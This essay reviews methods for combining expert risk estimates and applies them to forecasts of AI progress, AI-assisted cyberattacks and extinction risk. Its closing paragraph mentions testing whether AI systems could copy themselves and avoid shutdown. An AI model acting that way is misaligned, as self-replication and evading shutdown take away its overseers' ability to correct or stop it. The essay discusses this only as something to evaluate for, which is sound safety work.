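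A better method than averaging single estimates is to ask each expert for a range as well as a best guess, turn each answer into a probability distribution, average the distributions, and take the median of the result. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 49 panels, averaging medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining distributions with equal weights. Equal weighting also avoids having to judge which experts are better.

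### Bayesian networks, hierarchies and fuzzy numbers

Rae and Alexander object to methods that do much more processing. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each effect that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. An effect with four yes-or-no causes needs 16 probabilities, and experts have to supply them where there are no data. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, experts compare items two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other, and an algorithm turns the comparisons into weights. Fuzzy methods let an estimate belong partly to several categories, so a likelihood can be mostly "low" and slightly "medium".

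In a review, Zhang and Tai found more than thirty papers on maritime accidents alone that used Bayesian networks with expert opinions to estimate risk. Most of the papers suggested that the method was more objective and less biased, but none gave evidence that it was more accurate. Rae and Alexander find the same lack of evidence for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, and cite Warren's argument that some of its arithmetic is unsound.

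A network that combines good maintenance records with an engineer's calculations might still beat an unaided guess. Rae and Alexander limit their criticism to risk forecasting. But the rarity of accidents is a weak excuse for the lack of evidence. Researchers could ask experts questions with known answers, run the experts' answers through the algorithm, and see whether the output is closer to the truth than a plain average. Cooke and his colleagues have tested their own method in roughly this way for decades.

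### Weighting experts by their scores

That method is performance weighting, which Cooke developed and calls the classical model. It weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Colson and Cooke (2018) describe it in *Expert Elicitation*.

For every question, an expert gives a median and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Over ten seed questions, about one true value should fall outside the expert's ranges. A well-calibrated expert would have a 7% chance of missing three or more, a 1% chance of missing four or more, and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. Cooke's method uses a probability of this kind as a calibration score. Cooke calls this score "statistical accuracy", although it doesn't measure closeness to the true value. A second score rewards narrower ranges. The method weights each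 expert by the product of the two scores, but gives no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

Calibration scores vary far more than certainty scores, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, nine specialists answered 13 seed questions, and their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. Only two of them received any weight. Of the 320 experts whom Colson and Cooke scored across 33 panels, only 87 scored above 0.05, a conventional threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. These results support Rae and Alexander's warning that authority does not guarantee good estimates, but they also suggest that testing can identify the experts who make them.

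A fair test has to score the weights on questions that were not used to set them. Early tests gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that Clemen found that weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then no significant advantage across 40. Cooke has argued that their procedure, which removed one question at a time, was biased against weighting.

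Cooke and colleagues have the largest set of results, covering 49 panels, 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They set the weights using 80% of each panel's seed questions, scored the combination on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 panels. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided would be about one in five million.

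However, weighting won on the combined score because its ranges were narrower. On calibration alone, it did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Narrow ranges are useful to someone planning a budget, but a safety regulator might prefer a wide range that is more likely to contain the true value. The calibration figures are weak evidence either way, since a panel with ten seed questions leaves only two for each test.

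Weighting also improved the best guesses slightly. Averaging medians typically gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did. Most of that gain came from asking experts for ranges and combining them as distributions, since averaging medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights. The weights themselves account for a difference of only about 13%. Even that may overstate their benefit, because Cooke and colleagues don't describe holding back any questions for this comparison.

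It matters that the person who developed the method also did much of the work that supports it, although the data are public, so others can check them. Hanea, McBride and colleagues tried his weights on one year of their tournament data and found a slight but not statistically significant improvement over equal weights.

### Whether the scores carry over

Skill on seed questions may not predict skill on the question the organisation wants answered. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, hold that only experiments can show whether weighting experts unequally is useful. According to Rae and Alexander, they object that seed questions mostly test skill at describing probabilities. Someone who knows little but is well calibrated could outscore a specialist whose estimates are closer to the truth but whose ranges are too narrow. In that case, there is no reason to think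 the higher scorer will do better on the real question.

Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why good calibration would not carry over. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), he complained that his critics had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. The complaint also partly applies to Rae and Alexander. They discuss his method as an example of how hard expert judgement is to study, but omit its results when they conclude that no complicated processing has shown an advantage. The 49-panel analysis came later, but data from 45 earlier studies had been public since 2008.

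Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether differences between experts' scores are just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each shuffled expert had a random mix of the real experts' answers. If the differences were luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 panels, the experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such panels. So some experts are better calibrated than others, at least across one set of seed questions.

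That answers the charge that the scores are noise, but not Bolger and Rowe's main point. Both the shuffling and the 42-panel result compare seed questions with other seed questions, while the question of interest usually has no known answer. Hanea and colleagues say that seed questions must be representative of the real questions and use the same format, and that little is known about what makes a good seed question.

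For quantities such as fish catches or contaminated samples, seed questions can closely match what is being estimated, and Cooke's argument is stronger. An expert whose ranges were too narrow for this year's catch will probably make them too narrow for next year's. It is much less clear what seed question would resemble the chance of a plant exploding. Questions about how often valves stick could reveal which experts are overconfident about valves, but not who is right when one expert puts the chance of an explosion at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million. Performance weighting is therefore an exception to Rae and Alexander's claim about complicated methods, but it hasn't been shown to work on the estimates they worry about most.

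### Description instead of a single number

Rae and Alexander suggest two ways forward but do not commit to either. The first is to centre a risk assessment on a fuller description of uncertainty instead of a single probability. For the plant above, the analyst would report that three experts disagreed by a factor of 10,000, mostly over whether operators respond to alarms, and that nobody had data on this. The second is for practitioners to accept the constructivist view, treat an assessment as a way of communicating judgements, and judge its validity by its transparency.

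Either would make it harder for an assessment to reassure people without testing anything, a failure Rae and Alexander call probative blindness. A manager who is told that the estimate depends on alarms, rather than given only the figure "1 in 100,000", knows to go and watch what operators do when an alarm sounds.

The obvious objection to the constructivist remedy is that regulators set numerical limits. Rae and Alexander admit that the remedy is inconsistent with such limits, but they don't say what should replace them. A regulator could require a plant to meet the limit even on the most pessimistic credible estimate, or could require particular safeguards, such as a second relief valve, instead of a probability. The first option would be expensive and would give one pessimistic expert a veto. The second would still depend on judgement, because whoever writes the rule has to decide how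 many valves are enough.

Descriptions also bring back the problem of vague words. If "medium likelihood" means different things to different experts, so will "weak evidence" or "considerable uncertainty". It seems better to keep the numbers but report each expert's range and reasons alongside any average. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shares some of Bolger and Rowe's doubts about seed questions but rejects their view that policymakers need a single representation of an uncertain quantity. Hanea and colleagues accept that there are sometimes good reasons not to combine estimates, for instance when schools of thought differ widely, but say users usually need one combined figure.

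They have a point, because money spent on one hazard isn't available for another, so somebody has to rank the hazards. If an engineer underestimates every failure rate in a plant by a factor of ten, the order stays the same, and the operators can still replace the worst valve first. But choosing between a hazard that injures someone every year and one that might kill hundreds requires an estimate of how unlikely the disaster is, and a tenfold error in that estimate can reverse the decision.

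## What the argument implies for expert estimates of AI risk

Rae and Alexander's paper does not mention AI risk, so applying its tests to AI goes beyond what they wrote. But the tests fit AI closely, because the worst outcomes that people fear from AI have never happened and regulators want estimates of them anyway. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced systems to estimate and model large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the code doesn't define which methods count as state of the art.

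Alexander has since written about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and computer code) in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* (May 2026). He notes that people hold contradictory views about it with great confidence, and that they can't all be right. He also considers using it for safety work, such as drawing up fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram of how smaller failures could combine to cause an accident, and analysts use it to calculate the accident's probability. Alexander calls the validity of that figure "deeply questionable". He thinks the value of the analysis is in what people learn about the system while doing it, and that nobody can tell from the finished tree how much they learned. He does not discuss estimates of global catastrophe.

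### From benchmark scores to extinction

Estimates of AI risk depend on very different kinds of judgement. One expert might forecast the best AI system's score next year on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Another might estimate how much AI improves a criminal group's chance of completing one step of a cyberattack. A third might give a probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Rae and Alexander's conditions for trusting an expert apply to these questions to different degrees.

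| Question | Feedback | Reference class | Understood mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score next year | Within a year | Earlier scores on this and similar tests | Partly |
| AI's help with one attack step | From experiments, but rarely from real attacks | Past attacks, with patchy records | Partly, but defenders adapt |
| Extinction by 2100 | None in time to help | No agreed one | Disputed |

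Someone who forecasts AI benchmark results can make many forecasts and soon learn how accurate they were. There is much less data on cyberattacks, because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet. Researchers can still run experiments comparing novices who get help from AI with novices who don't, but no experiment of that kind can test an estimate of extinction risk.

### What forecasters got right and wrong

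The best test so far of forecasts in this area is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, and its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 questions had known answers, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

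Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which supports Rae and Alexander's case for combining forecasts in a simple way.

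Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. This gap is much clearer than the advantage underwriters or helicopter pilots had over their comparison groups, and it is evidence against any blanket claim that experts forecast no better than lay people.

However, individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute partly attributes this to the choice of questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Much of the participants' advantage over the public may therefore have come from knowing how rarely things change, which offers little help in judging whether an unprecedented event will occur.

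On AI, both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. These are the average probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
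| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably happened because language models improved faster than most people expected. Counted as a single result, they favour the experts by perhaps 2.5 to 1.

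Optimism about technology may also explain part of the experts' lead. They expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology too, and that optimism made them less accurate there. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

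Newer forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, found that median forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were mostly close, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same experts repeatedly over three years. In one round, the median expert expected a score of 14% on a coding benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a model reached 33% soon after the survey.

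The larger errors in forecasts of AI benchmarks are all underestimates. When most forecasters underestimate progress, averaging their forecasts does not remove the error.

People can easily misread a forecast, as happened with one question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Experts read several scenarios for AI in 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would later say that each one matched reality best. Their average answer for rapid progress was 23%. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* presented this as 23% odds of rapid progress, and the institute's own report used similar language until readers objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who felt sure that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance of everybody choosing it, but only the second expert's answer is a probability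 of rapid progress.

Asking the same people again has an advantage over one-off surveys, because it shows which individuals changed their minds and, later, whether those changes brought them closer to the truth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the median date that AI researchers gave for human-level AI moved from 2061 in one survey to 2047 in a later one, but leaves open whether they had learned something or were following an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. In June 2026, the panel repeated a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040, as the institute explains in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

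### Expert estimates in models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to connect benchmark scores to real harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack into four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. It divides the chance of success into steps. Experts then estimate how each number would change if criminals had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.

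In a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (December 2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine types of attack. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine took part, and they estimated only one of the attack scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. Even that scenario required up to 50 best guesses from each expert, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

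The procedure follows much of Rae and Alexander's advice, but the answers still had problems. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the baseline for attacks without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when further from the group's average, as they should if they take disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the group was right, because all nine experts could be far from the true value.

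The SaferAI team (Murray and colleagues) also ran a small test in which an expert reviewed twelve probabilities for attacks without AI. The team had secretly falsified three of the probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but there is some historical record for the attacks he was judging, so it is weaker evidence of whether he could spot a bad estimate of how a future AI would change such attacks.

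For the other eight scenarios, the team simulated experts by telling a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Over the whole scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's. The model also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI, although the team had told it that the more capable AI could do everything the weaker one could.

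It isn't clear that the human experts' estimates deserve more trust, since nobody has checked them against outcomes either. But five characters played by one model probably share most of its errors, so averaging their estimates is a poor substitute for asking five people. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind of systems whose danger is in question.

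Language models are getting better at forecasting ordinary events. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters beat a team of AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The professionals won again in spring 2026, but by a smaller margin, according to *FutureEval spring results*. This improvement makes simulated experts more credible on questions like those in the contest, which people can settle within months. It doesn't show that they can estimate how much damage criminals would do with an AI that doesn't exist yet.

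Splitting an attack into steps causes further problems. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate different steps, so that the combined estimate matches no realistic attack. The steps also depend on one another, because an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. If two steps each have a 50% chance of success, both succeed 25% of the time when they are independent, but 50% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence, and warn that models covering only some kinds of attack may underestimate the total risk.

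Jackson and colleagues' report, published in September 2026 after a workshop with 22 experts, describes validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. This criticism comes from within the field, since Murray co-wrote the report. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. Researchers could run a randomised trial of how much AI helps novice hackers with a task, then compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. Performance weighting usually lacks seed questions about the quantities in the model itself, and such a trial would provide one.

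Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, so they avoid the claim that Rae and Alexander object to most. But Murray and colleagues also hope that regulators will eventually use such models to help set risk limits, which would require the numbers to be close to the truth. Choosing between defences requires less accuracy, since two models that give different estimates of the yearly damage may still rank the same defence highest.

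Developers also want numbers for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of such an argument about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in every part. If the developer were 95% confident in each part, its confidence in the conclusion would be about 70%.

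An assessor who says "99.3%" should be wrong about once in 143 claims, so checking their calibration would take hundreds of similar claims with known answers. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach for claims about the future. But they found that trying to produce the numbers can improve the safety case, and Alexander says much the same about fault trees.

### Probabilities of extinction

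The lack of feedback is most severe for extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that forecasters in this area are slow to learn how accurate they are and have few good short-term substitutes for the outcomes that matter. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter putting it at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less.

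The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so the short-term scores are little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to believe. The test is limited because few of the questions concerned AI and none covered more than three years. Answers to more questions will be available in 2030.

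Discussion hasn't settled the matter either. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. It chose them because they disagreed, so their estimates don't represent experts in general. They spent eight weeks reading and arguing, and each side could summarise the other's case well. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of the two final figures is about 10% and the geometric mean about 1.5%, so the choice of average could change a government's priorities.

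The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that might change people's minds, but one of the best they found should close only about 5% of the gap. They disagreed more deeply about what to compare AI with. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most continents. Nobody has a record of past forecasts that could show which comparison is appropriate.

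Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that such numbers should not guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to past cases or by deriving it from a reliable theory. Scientists can do both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to calculate how often large ones occur. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither comparable cases nor an adequate theory for extinction from AI, which leaves only the forecaster's own judgement.

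Rae and Alexander also argue that a good forecasting record can't validate such a judgement, because scores barely depend on whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes about a hundred million forecasts for the first to reliably score higher on a standard measure.

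That number is so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions and so have different luck. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if the true probabilities were spread evenly below 1%. So a tendency to exaggerate small risks is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But nobody has a thousand unrelated questions that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor still have reason to doubt whether a forecaster's skill carries over to questions like that.

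Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they say that anyone who uses these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' because domain experts forecast worse. The tournament's scores showed no such difference overall, and the experts did better on AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. This is plausible, but experts also tend to play down risks that they are responsible for managing, and many AI researchers work for the companies that build AI systems.

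A reader objects in a comment under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restricting AI development would do more harm than good, as Narayanan and Kapoor maintain. The objection is sound, and Rae and Alexander's argument supports it. They deny that anyone has shown such estimates to be accurate, which applies equally to an estimate of 0.12% and one of 20%.

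The right government response then depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom and impose costs. Regulators of nuclear and chemical plants usually put it on the operator, who has to show that the plant is safe enough. Without a reliable risk estimate, AI development would continue under the first rule and stop under the second. Expert forecasts can't settle which rule is right for AI, because that depends on how much freedom and benefit people would give up to avoid a danger they can't measure.

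Governments can still look for measures that make sense under either rule. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader who objected wants policies that also help if the risk is high. Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities is a good candidate. In the 2023 discussions, both sides said they would change their estimates depending on whether evaluators found AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown.
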